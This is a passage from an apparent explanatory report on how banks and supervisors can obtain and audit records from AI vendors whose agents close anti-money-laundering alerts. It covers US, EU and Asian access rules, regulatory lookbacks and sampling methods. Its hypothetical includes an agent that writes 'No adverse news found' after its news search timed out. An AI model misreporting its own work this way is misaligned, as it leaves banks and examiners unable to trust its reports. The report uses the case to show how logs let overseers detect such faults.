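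The Bank Service Company Act lets federal banking supervisors examine certain services a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises. The OCC reminded suppliers of this power when it asked for comments on community banks' suppliers in late 2025, according to *OCC requests feedback on community banks’ engagement*, an alert from the law firm Hudson Cook.

The Act lists clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work. An agent that retrieves records, adds up deposits and drafts a note seems to fit. Supervisors have long used the Act to examine banks' technology suppliers. Tarnwood could argue that deciding whether a customer looks suspicious falls outside that list, but a vendor that wants to sell to banks has little to gain from the argument.

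It is less clear whether supervisors could use the Act to examine the model developer. The Act applies when a bank has a service performed for it "by contract or otherwise", and a supervisor could rely on "or otherwise" where the bank has no contract with the developer. The developer would reply that it sells generated text to Tarnwood and performs no service for the bank. That reply is weaker if the prompts it receives include Larkfield's transactions.

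The power belongs to the supervisor, so it doesn't give the bank copies of the vendor's records. The supervisor can also inspect only the records that the vendor kept. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, has had no such power over vendors since its temporary authority expired at the end of 2001.

Supervisors have paid most attention to core providers, the companies that run banks' main account systems. Campbell (2026) reports in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that supervisors complain these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include a September statement on supervising certain services that core providers supply to community banks. FIS is a large core provider, so examiners know it well. They may never have visited a start-up like Tarnwood, and will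 usually ask the bank for the records first.

### Guidance on vendors is about to change

The 2023 interagency guidance on third-party risk advises banks to negotiate contracts that cover access to records, audits, subcontractors and termination, and that acknowledge supervisors' right to examine the vendor's work. The guidance covers the developer only through the vendor's agreements with its own suppliers. Because it is guidance, it doesn't bind the bank or Tarnwood.

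In September 2026 the banking agencies and the NCUA proposed to replace the 2023 guidance on third-party risk management. They later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in effect until the agencies adopt a final version.

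According to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies' proposal would not make any particular contract term an expectation for every vendor relationship. An examiner could not make an adverse finding solely because a contract lacks a term the examiner considers best practice, so a missing log-export clause would not be a fault in itself. But the agencies would still act on violations of law, and Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that banks would remain liable for what their providers do when performing regulated banking activities. If the bank couldn't test its alert reviews because Tarnwood had the only log, the examiner could criticise the compliance programme without mentioning the contract.

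The proposal would reserve heightened oversight for relationships where a failure could cause a non-trivial violation of law, material financial harm or significant disruption, and where there is a material likelihood that it will. An agent that closes alerts alone meets the first condition, because wrongly closing an alert can lead the bank not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Whether it meets the second depends on its error rate, which the bank can't estimate without records. The bank therefore needs the log to justify treating Tarnwood as low risk.

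The agencies also warn that if a vendor won't provide information reasonably needed to assess and monitor it, public sources may not be an adequate substitute. This makes a contractual right to information more valuable, even though no particular clause would be expected.

### The vendor parts of Bulletin 2026-54

When another company provides or hosts the AI, examiners using the OCC's November framework may consider the provider's access, changes to the model or service, notice of incidents, use of data, contractual responsibility and concentration risk, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Concentration risk arises when many banks, or many functions in one bank, depend on the same supplier.

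According to another National Law Review article, the framework also covers how much the bank can see of the agents a vendor operates. An ordinary security review wouldn't reveal that Tarnwood had given its agent a new tool last month, though it might establish that Tarnwood encrypts its data and controls its passwords.

Changes in functionality are a particular problem because a vendor can make them without the bank signing anything. A vendor may switch models or add agents under an existing contract, according to the law firm Polsinelli, cited in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. If Tarnwood replaced the model on 18 May, the bank could learn little from its earlier tests about Larkfield's closure on the 19th, and it might not know the model had changed.

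Steptoe advises banks to check whether their contracts and monitoring adequately address auditability, the agent's permissions and responsibility for errors. Crowell & Moring says that assessing whether an agent stayed within its authority may require system activity records. When a vendor runs the agent, the vendor holds those records.

The April model-risk guidance from the OCC discusses how to validate products from vendors, but it doesn't apply to agents like Tarnwood's.

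The framework and the September proposal seem to differ on model developers. The framework draws attention to "nested" AI, in which a vendor's product depends on another company's model. Under the proposal, a vendor's use of a subcontractor would not by itself create a separate relationship for the bank to oversee. The two are compatible if the bank has to know which model it depends on but can find out through Tarnwood, which must then be required to tell it.

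### Access rights in Europe and Asia

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is the most specific of the foreign rules. Every contract for technology services must ensure that the bank can get its data back in an easily accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent, stops operating or loses the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. Alert review is probably such a function, because its failure could seriously impair the bank's compliance with the law.

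DORA's subcontracting rules extend those access rights to subcontractors that effectively underpin such a service. That surely includes a subcontractor whose model reads the evidence and proposes the disposition. EU authorities also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. The first list, from November 2025, included FIS, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

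UK rules require a bank that outsources an important function to ensure that its auditors and regulators can access the related data and the supplier's premises. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, expects equivalent rights over material subcontractors. MAS expects contracts for material services to let it inspect the supplier and its subcontractors and obtain the records they hold. The HKMA's 2001 outsourcing policy concentrates on the direct supplier, whose contract should allow the HKMA to inspect the outsourced work.

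| Legal route | Direct vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| US Bank Service Company Act | Yes, for covered services | Uncertain |
| US 2023 guidance | Through the contract; not binding | Only through the vendor's own contracts |
| EU DORA | Yes, through compulsory contract terms | Yes, if the model underpins an important service |
| UK outsourcing rules | Yes | Through the contract, if the subcontracting is material |
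| Singapore outsourcing rules | Yes | Through the contract, for material services |
| Hong Kong outsourcing policy | Yes, through the contract | Mostly stops at the vendor |

A developer may argue that it is not a subcontractor but is more like a company that sells the vendor software. The comparison is fair if Tarnwood runs the model on its own servers, but not if the developer processes Larkfield's transactions for each alert. Either way, a right to inspect the developer is of little use two years later if the developer deletes prompts after 30 days.

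### Highly sensitive information in examinations

A vendor may worry more about where copies of its records end up than about an examiner reading them. The OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) summarises a statement that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued on 16 July 2026. The joint statement sets out a coordinated approach to identifying documents that could be highly sensitive, and options for reducing how much of this material the agencies collect and store. The agencies also commit to notifying affected banks of a material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours, subject to legal considerations.

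The OCC's summary doesn't define highly sensitive information or mention prompts or models, so a bank has to argue from the purpose of the statement. The prompts for Larkfield's alert are a strong candidate because they contain the customer's transactions and 38 counterparties. Prompts in other cases may also reveal that the bank filed a SAR. System instructions are a reasonable candidate too, because a launderer could use them to learn which patterns tend to lead the agent to close an alert.

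The agencies refer to the sensitivity of supervised banks' data, and unpublished model documentation is harder to fit under that description. A developer's training methods are not the bank's data, and leaking them would not necessarily endanger the bank. Details of a security weakness in the model would fit better than details that are only valuable to a competitor.

Even where the statement applies, it concerns collection and storage, so it gives Tarnwood no ground for refusing to let an examiner see a prompt. The bank could propose that the examiner read the system instructions on the bank's own screen and keep only notes. The 72-hour promise is also made to banks, so Tarnwood would need the bank to agree to pass on a warning, as far as the rules on supervisory information allow.

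### One request after the vendor has failed

Suppose Tarnwood goes bankrupt in March 2028 and its cloud account closes in April. In October an examiner picks the Larkfield alert and asks why the bank closed it. The table shows how the most important contract terms affect this request.

| Term | What the contract should specify | After Tarnwood has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Log export | A daily copy of prompts, tool results, errors and drafts, in a documented format that other software can read | Works, because the bank already has the records |
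| Notice of model changes | The dated version of the model and prompt, before each change takes effect | Works if the bank kept the notices |
| Retention after termination | A period that matches the bank's schedule, and return of the data before deletion | Probably fails |
| Cooperation with examinations | A deadline in days, access for supervisors and staff who can explain the log | Fails, because the staff have left |
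| Subcontractors | A list of every company that receives prompts, with the same duties for each | Helps only if one of them still has records and owes them to the bank |
| Escrow | An outside agent that holds the system instructions, test reports and guide to the log format | Works if Tarnwood kept the deposit up to date |

Retention and cooperation clauses depend on Tarnwood, which no longer exists. In a US bankruptcy, the trustee can reject a contract that costs more than it brings in, which would leave the bank with a claim for money instead of the log it needs. The supervisors' power to examine Tarnwood doesn't help either, because there are no premises left to visit. The developer would probably have deleted the prompts long before, and it might have known only Tarnwood's account, with nothing to connect a prompt to this bank.

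If the bank had only its own records, it could show the examiner the deposits, its database's query log and a case note ending in "No adverse news found". None of these would show that the agent had not checked the news, so the bank could tell the examiner in good faith that the agent had.

With the daily export, the examiner would see the timeout. The bank would have to admit that it closed the alert without a news search, but it could run one now and look for other closures with the same fault.

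The export still has to be complete and searchable. An entry that reads "prompt version 41" doesn't show what the prompt said if the text was only on Tarnwood's servers. Screen images would preserve the words, but nobody could search them for timeouts across 40,000 alerts. The export would be only about 220 MB a day, so its size doesn't justify leaving out the tool results.

A bank can test all this while the vendor is in business. Each quarter, someone who can't log in to Tarnwood's systems should pick a closed alert and try to reconstruct it from the bank's copies. Any record they have to ask Tarnwood for is missing from the export.

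Other contract terms help the bank know what it is exporting. Mayer Brown suggests treating each agent that a provider deploys in a managed service as a separate use, with the same permitted scope in the contract and the bank's inventory. The parties may limit remedies to material breaches of that scope, but the provider should still report smaller ones. For example, if Tarnwood's agent closed an alert of a type it was only allowed to recommend closing, the bank should hear about it even if the customer proved harmless.

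### What vendors can reasonably keep secret

Tarnwood rents a model that its competitors can also rent. Its own contribution is largely the system instructions, the tools and the checks around them. A competitor could copy a leaked prompt within a day, much faster than it could copy a conventional software product. Tarnwood's validation reports may also contain other clients' data. If 200 banks each demanded their own audit, the audits would take up most of its staff's time.

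Developers have a similar concern about disclosing hidden reasoning, because competitors can train their own models on it. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for not showing users the raw reasoning.

These are good arguments for protecting source code, model weights and raw reasoning, none of which an examiner needs to understand one closed alert. They don't justify withholding the log of the bank's own case, since the fact that a search for "Larkfield Gardens" timed out is not a Tarnwood trade secret. The arguments apply only partly to system instructions, which are commercially valuable but also contain the rules under which the agent closed the alert.

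The law reduces the risk of showing the instructions to a supervisor. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and bank examination records. Tarnwood may worry more that the bank could give the instructions to a rival vendor when the contract ends.

One compromise uses the hashes described earlier for logs. Tarnwood gives the bank a hash of each prompt version on the day it goes live and deposits the text with an escrow agent. The bank can't read the text, but if an examiner asks for version 41, the escrow agent releases it and anyone can check it against the hash. Without the deposit, if Tarnwood failed, the bank would be left with a hash of a document that nobody has. Even while Tarnwood is in business, a bank that can't read the prompts can't notice if they tell the AI agent to treat all garden centres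 as low risk. Tarnwood could reduce this problem by letting a few of the bank's staff read the prompts under a confidentiality agreement, without taking copies.

Banks can also share the work of checking a vendor. DORA and the UK rules allow pooled audits, in which several clients send one team. The September proposal encourages consortia for shared due diligence and standard contracts. A pooled audit can establish that Tarnwood records errors properly, but each bank still needs the log of its own alerts.

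Standard contracts would help small banks most, since they have little power to change a vendor's terms. In January 2026 the American Bankers Association urged the OCC to modernise how it examines third-party providers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) followed a meeting of banks, generative AI and cloud companies, and current and former regulators. A similar meeting could agree on a common log format, which would cost vendors little and reveal none of their instructions.

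Until then, a small bank that can win only one concession should ask for the daily export of complete logs. If Tarnwood refuses, the bank could route the agent's traffic through its own gateway and record the prompts and tool results there, if Tarnwood's system allows it. If Tarnwood refuses that too, the bank should not let the agent close alerts.

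## Reviewing closed alerts again when a regulator orders it

An examiner usually asks about one alert or a small sample. A regulator that has lost confidence in a bank's reviews may instead order a lookback, in which the bank re-examines years of past reviews. FinCEN describes a "SAR lookback" as a historical analysis of transaction data, done so that the bank can file the suspicious activity reports (SARs) it missed. A bank can also start a lookback itself if it finds a fault in its monitoring.

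Regulators usually order a lookback in a consent order, a binding settlement with the bank. The bank pays an outside consultant to do the work.

### The orders against TD Bank and Bank of America

In October 2024, FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, partly because it had failed for more than a decade to monitor trillions of dollars of domestic transactions. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) requires a lookback, and so does the OCC's order against the same bank. The OCC's order against Bank of America, announced on 23 December 2024, requires two lookbacks, one of which covers negotiable instruments, such as cheques and money orders.

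| | TD Bank, OCC | TD Bank, FinCEN | Bank of America, OCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | The OCC's examiner-in-charge sets it in writing | From 2018 until the new monitoring system is fully in place | Not fixed; the bank proposes the scope and the examiner can object |
| Population | Unreported suspicious activity, including poorly supported decisions not to file; past SARs | Customer activity, including Zelle payments, links to high-risk countries and transactions that raised no alert because of gaps in monitoring | As for TD Bank, but based on faults found in the monitoring system; a separate review of negotiable instruments |
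| Choice of consultant | The bank proposes one within 60 days; the examiner can object | The bank chooses; a monitor picked by FinCEN oversees the work | The bank proposes one for each review; the examiner can object |
| Final report | Within 30 days of finishing | Within 18 months of the report on scope, and by April 2027 | Within 60 days of finishing, unless the agreed plan differs |
| If the bank disagrees about a SAR | The consultant lists the case and the bank's reasons | The bank must file anyway | The consultant lists the case and the bank's reasons |
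| Possible extension | More subjects or a longer period | A longer period, back to 2012 at most | More subjects or a longer period |

The part about poorly supported decisions not to file matters most for an agent's closures, because a poorly explained closure can be reviewed again even if nobody has found anything wrong with the customer. The OCC also requires both banks to document the key facts behind each decision not to file, and to keep adequate documentation of how alerts were resolved. The October 2025 answer that excuses banks from explaining decisions not to file concerns the general rules, so a bank under an order like these should assume it still has to explain them unless the OCC has changed the order.

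FinCEN requires candidates for TD Bank's monitor to certify that they haven't worked for the bank in the past two years and have no relationship with it, and the bank can't hire the monitor for two years after the monitorship ends. The monitor can require changes to the lookback consultant's contract. Bank of America must give the OCC its assessment of each consultant's independence, along with the proposed contract and work plan. Its consultants must also send the examiner any draft report they give the bank, which makes it hard for the bank to get findings softened without the examiner noticing.

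When TD Bank's consultant, the monitor or FinCEN recommends a SAR under FinCEN's order, the bank must file it. The bank has 90 days from the final report and can take one 60-day extension without asking. If the report arrives at the end of April 2027 and the bank takes the extension, the last SARs will be due in late September, almost ten years after the oldest transactions. The bank may also face another fine, because the OCC (2024) kept the right to impose one based on what its own lookback finds.

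Neither TD Bank nor its regulators appear to have published results from the lookback reviews. TD said in its 2025 annual report only that it had continued to make progress on them. Head Topics' *TD Bank Targets 2027 U.S. Compliance Completion Amid Cost Cuts* (2026) reports that in December 2026 TD expected to finish management's part of the wider remediation in 2027 and had spent $561 million on that remediation during the year. It spent $507 million the year before, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation* (2025). The lookbacks account for an unknown share of both sums. SARs are confidential, so the public may never learn much about what the reviewers found.

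More is known about Bank of America, though the information may not have come from its lookbacks. On 13 October 2026 FinCEN fined it $1.2 billion, and the OCC's own $750 million penalty counts towards that sum. The OCC found that the bank had filed no SAR for 18 to 44 percent of potentially suspicious activity, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026). The bank had too few investigators, and its software sometimes failed to open a case. Failures to escalate continued for more than a year after the 2024 order, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties After Regulators Identify Serious Anti-Money Laundering* (2026). FinCEN has now ordered the bank to work with a third party on a further review of past transactions, according to Mundo Now's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026).

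### Choosing which closures to review

Suppose a regulator orders the bank that closed the Larkfield Gardens alert to carry out a lookback. The order covers the 40,000 alerts the bank closed in 2026 on its agent's recommendation. The figures in this example are invented.

The consultant starts with the monitoring system's list, which shows 43,600 alerts for the year. The case files account for 40,000 closures and 3,500 escalations, so 100 alerts have no investigation. Those 100 are the consultant's first finding, and people should review all of them. The consultant should also ask what the monitoring system failed to flag. Some of Bank of America's unreported activity never became a case, so no sample of closed alerts would have included it.

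Next, the consultant retrieves a few fields for every closure, such as the alert type, the customer's risk rating, the agent's version and the status of each tool call. The consultant can then sort the closures into groups and take more files from the riskier ones, which is called stratified sampling. Only the sampled files need the full log and snapshots. If a sampled file is missing, the consultant shouldn't replace it, because the alerts with missing records may be those the bank handled worst. Someone should investigate that alert again from the transaction database, and the report should mention the missing file.

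A closure counts as wrong here if the bank should have escalated the alert. A wrong closure doesn't always mean the bank missed a SAR, since a Level 2 investigation might still have found an innocent explanation.

| Group | Closures | Reviewed | Wrong | Rate | Estimated wrong closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one tool call failed | 1,200 | 150 | 9 | 6% | 72 |
| Cash alerts, no failed calls | 6,800 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 136 |
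| Other alerts on high-risk customers, no failed calls | 2,000 | 150 | 3 | 2% | 40 |
| Everything else | 30,000 | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 40,000 | 800 | 16 | – | 248 |

Weighting each group by its size gives 248 wrong closures, or about 0.6 percent. Dividing 16 by 800 gives 2 percent, or 800 wrong closures, which is too high because the sample deliberately overrepresents risky files. A simple random sample of 800 would have included only about 24 closures with a failed call. One or two of those would have been wrong, which is too few to show that the group was a problem.

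### Reviewing files without the agent's answer

Reviewers who see "close: seasonal trade" at the top of a file tend to look for reasons to agree. The consultant should therefore hide the agent's disposition, note and stated reasoning, and the analyst's confirmation. Reviewers could still guess that every file ended in closure, so it helps to mix in 200 alerts that the bank escalated.

Reviewers need to be able to search the bank's data as it stood on the day the alert was closed, because the records the agent retrieved won't show what it failed to look up. For Larkfield, one reviewer might ask for the branches the customer used last year, which the agent's note didn't mention. Reviewers should then decide separately whether the bank should have escalated the alert at the time and whether it has reason to suspect the customer now. A newspaper report from 2029 is relevant only to the second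 question.

Two people should judge each file independently, because experienced investigators also disagree. Suppose both would escalate 12 of the 800 closures, and only one of them would escalate another 40. They agree on 95 percent of the files, which sounds reassuring. But if each escalates 4 percent at random, they will agree about 92.3 percent of the time by chance, since nearly every file is a closure. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

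kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.95 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or about 0.35, which is weak on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third reviewer settles the 40 disputed files and finds that 4 were wrong, bringing the total number of wrong files to 16. With agreement this low, the consultant should find out what the reviewers disagree about before using the 16 to judge the agent. They may be reading the bank's policy differently.

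Before it sees any results, the bank also has to decide how many wrong closures it will tolerate. FinCEN found that Bank of America had no objective limit on missed suspicious activity for most of the period FinCEN examined, according to The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026). The article also warns banks not to rerun a test merely because they dislike the result. Drawing a second sample of closed alerts because the first gave a bad result would be the same mistake.

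When errors cluster in a group, the consultant reviews more or all of that group. In this example, the group is the 1,200 closures with a failed call. One reviewer would need about 790 hours, at 45 minutes a file, for the 1,050 that nobody has reviewed yet.

### What a clean sample of 300 can miss

Suppose the consultant had instead drawn 300 files at random from all 40,000 closures and found none wrong. If 1 percent of the closures were wrong, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. So the bank could say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The result is still compatible with up to about 400 wrong closures among the 40,000.

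This limit holds only if reviewers recognise every wrong closure they see. If they catch 80 percent, the limit rises to about 1.25 percent, or 500 closures. The consultant can estimate the catch rate by adding test files with known errors.

A random sample will usually miss a small number of serious errors. Suppose 20 of the closures involve one laundering network. A random sample of 300 has an 86 percent chance of missing all 20. The consultant would need to review almost 5,600 files to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Even then, a reviewer who gets just one of the 20 may see nothing wrong with it, because the pattern appears only when someone compares the customers.

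It is better to look for such cases directly. The consultant can review every closure above a certain amount, link closed alerts that share an address, a device or a counterparty, and check police inquiries received since the closure. The consultant still needs the random sample, because it is the only part of the work that supports an estimate for all 40,000 closures.

### One fault in hundreds of files

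Unlike a team of analysts, whose mistakes differ, an agent with one faulty line in its prompt can make the same mistake in every alert it handles. Software could repeat a mistake this way long before banks used agents. From April 2020 to September 2024, the brokerage Merrill Lynch investigated only groups of alerts with a risk score of 20 or higher, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*.

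Ordinary quality assurance can make this worse. A bank that checks ten files per analyst each month reviews 200 files if it has 20 analysts, but only ten if it replaces them with one agent and keeps the same rule.

Larkfield's note reported no adverse news even though the search had timed out. Suppose the same thing happened in 840 of the 40,000 closures, about 2 percent. A random sample of 300 would contain about six, and almost certainly at least one. But most of the 840 customers would have no bad news to find, so closing the alert was usually right. If reviewers recorded only wrong closures, the sample would probably show no sign of the fault. Reviewers should also open the agent's log after making their own decision and record any step that went wrong.

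Once someone has noticed the fault, the bank can search complete logs for every closure in which no news search succeeded before the agent proposed its disposition. Within minutes it has a list of 840 alerts, including Larkfield. It can run all the missing searches in under three hours, even at ten seconds each. Perhaps 30 of them turn up a relevant article that appeared before the closure. Analysts then reopen those 30 alerts, and the bank adds a dated correction to the other 810 files.

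If human analysts had investigated the alerts, the bank would have to reread the files, because a note of "no adverse news" looks the same whether or not the analyst ran the search. The bank might also interview the staff, but few people can remember how a website was working on a particular morning two years ago.

The search works only if the fault was recorded in a field. If the news tool returned an empty list when it failed, the bank would need the network gateway's record to find those failures. Errors of judgement leave no status code. The bank can still find some of them from the transactions, for example by listing every closed alert with same-day deposits at different branches and checking which notes mention those deposits. It would be much harder to find every alert in which the agent gave too much weight to a plausible explanation.

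A bank that can find 840 faulty files in minutes also has little excuse for not looking for them. If it discovers the fault and does nothing about the files, an examiner will be able to count from the log exactly how many customers it ignored.

### Using an agent to check another agent's closures

No US regulator appears to have said publicly whether an agent may perform a lookback. The lookback terms in the three orders don't mention AI. They require an independent consultant, and the OCC also wants the consultant to report its tools and methods. Bank of America must describe any tools it proposes to use in its lookbacks before the work starts. A consultant could therefore propose an agent, but the examiner would know about it and could refuse.

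The best argument for using an agent is that it could read every file, including the 20 from the laundering network that a sample would probably miss. At 45 minutes a file, reviewing all 40,000 closures once would take people 30,000 hours, or about a year's work for 17 of them. An agent that needs 17 seconds a file would finish in eight days. It could also compare customers across files, which people do badly when they review one case at a time.

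The main objection is that two agents may miss the same things. If both use the same model, or models trained on similar text, both may accept seasonal trade as an explanation and overlook the second branch. Their agreement would then be mistaken for confirmation. Using the same news supplier or customer database creates a similar problem even if the models differ. The reviewer may also lack independence, because consulting firms also promote agents for alert review, and a firm that supplied the bank's agent would be checking its own product.

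A person also has to be accountable for the result. The consultant signs a report to the regulator, and the bank files SARs about customers based on it.

It seems reasonable to let a second agent search all the files, provided that people make the decisions and have already judged a blind sample. That sample shows what share of the wrong closures the agent catches. Suppose it flags 14 of the 16 closures that people found to be wrong, or 88 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval runs from 64 to 97 percent, so the consultant would want to test the agent on more known errors before relying on it. If the agent also flags 5 percent of the sound closures, people will have about 2,200 files to review instead of 40,000. They should still review a random sample of the files it didn't flag, since these would include any errors that both agents missed.

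This arrangement would be hard to defend if the second agent came from the same supplier as the first, or if the consultant treated unflagged files as cleared. An examiner might also reasonably insist that only people review the files of high-risk customers.

### A retrieval drill

A bank can test whether it could support a lookback before a regulator orders one. Internal audit picks 60 closed alerts at random and adds ten likely to cause trouble. These might include the oldest closure on file, one by a retired version of the agent, one from a previous case-management system and one from a vendor the bank no longer uses. Staff who didn't build or run the agent then have to produce all 70 files.

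Each file should contain the alert, the prompt and policy versions, every tool call with its result, the draft and final notes, and the confirmation of the closure. Someone who has never seen the cases reads ten of the files and answers five questions about each: what triggered the alert, what the agent retrieved, what failed, which policy applied, and who confirmed the closure.

The second half of the drill tests whether the bank can find a fault across many files. An engineer makes a test copy of a month's logs and plants 20 failed news searches in it, with matching gateway records. Some searches return an error, some return an empty list, and some fail twice before succeeding. A good query should leave out the ones that eventually succeed. The person writing the query knows the test concerns failed searches but not how many there are or what they look like.

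No regulator has set pass marks for such a drill, so those below are suggestions.

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Alerts on the monitoring system's list that have a matching investigation | All, or a written reason for each gap |
| Random files with every required record | 60 of 60 |
| Difficult files with every required record | 10 of 10 |
| Time to produce the files | The first within one working day, all 70 within five |
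| Hash chains that verify | All |
| Requests for help to the vendor or the agent's engineers | None |
| Correct answers from the outside reader | At least 48 of 50, with no failed search overlooked |
| Planted faults | The query finds every search that never succeeded and no others |

If all 60 random files are complete, the bank can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of its files have gaps. Among 40,000 files, that could still leave almost 2,000 incomplete, so a bank with the time should sample more files. The ten difficult files don't count towards this estimate because audit chose them rather than drawing them at random.

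Complete recent files and incomplete old ones suggest that the bank lost records when it changed systems. It may still be able to recover them from a backup. If the query misses the empty lists, the bank should add the gateway's log to the search and run the drill again. It should also repeat the drill whenever it changes its vendor, log format or case-management system.
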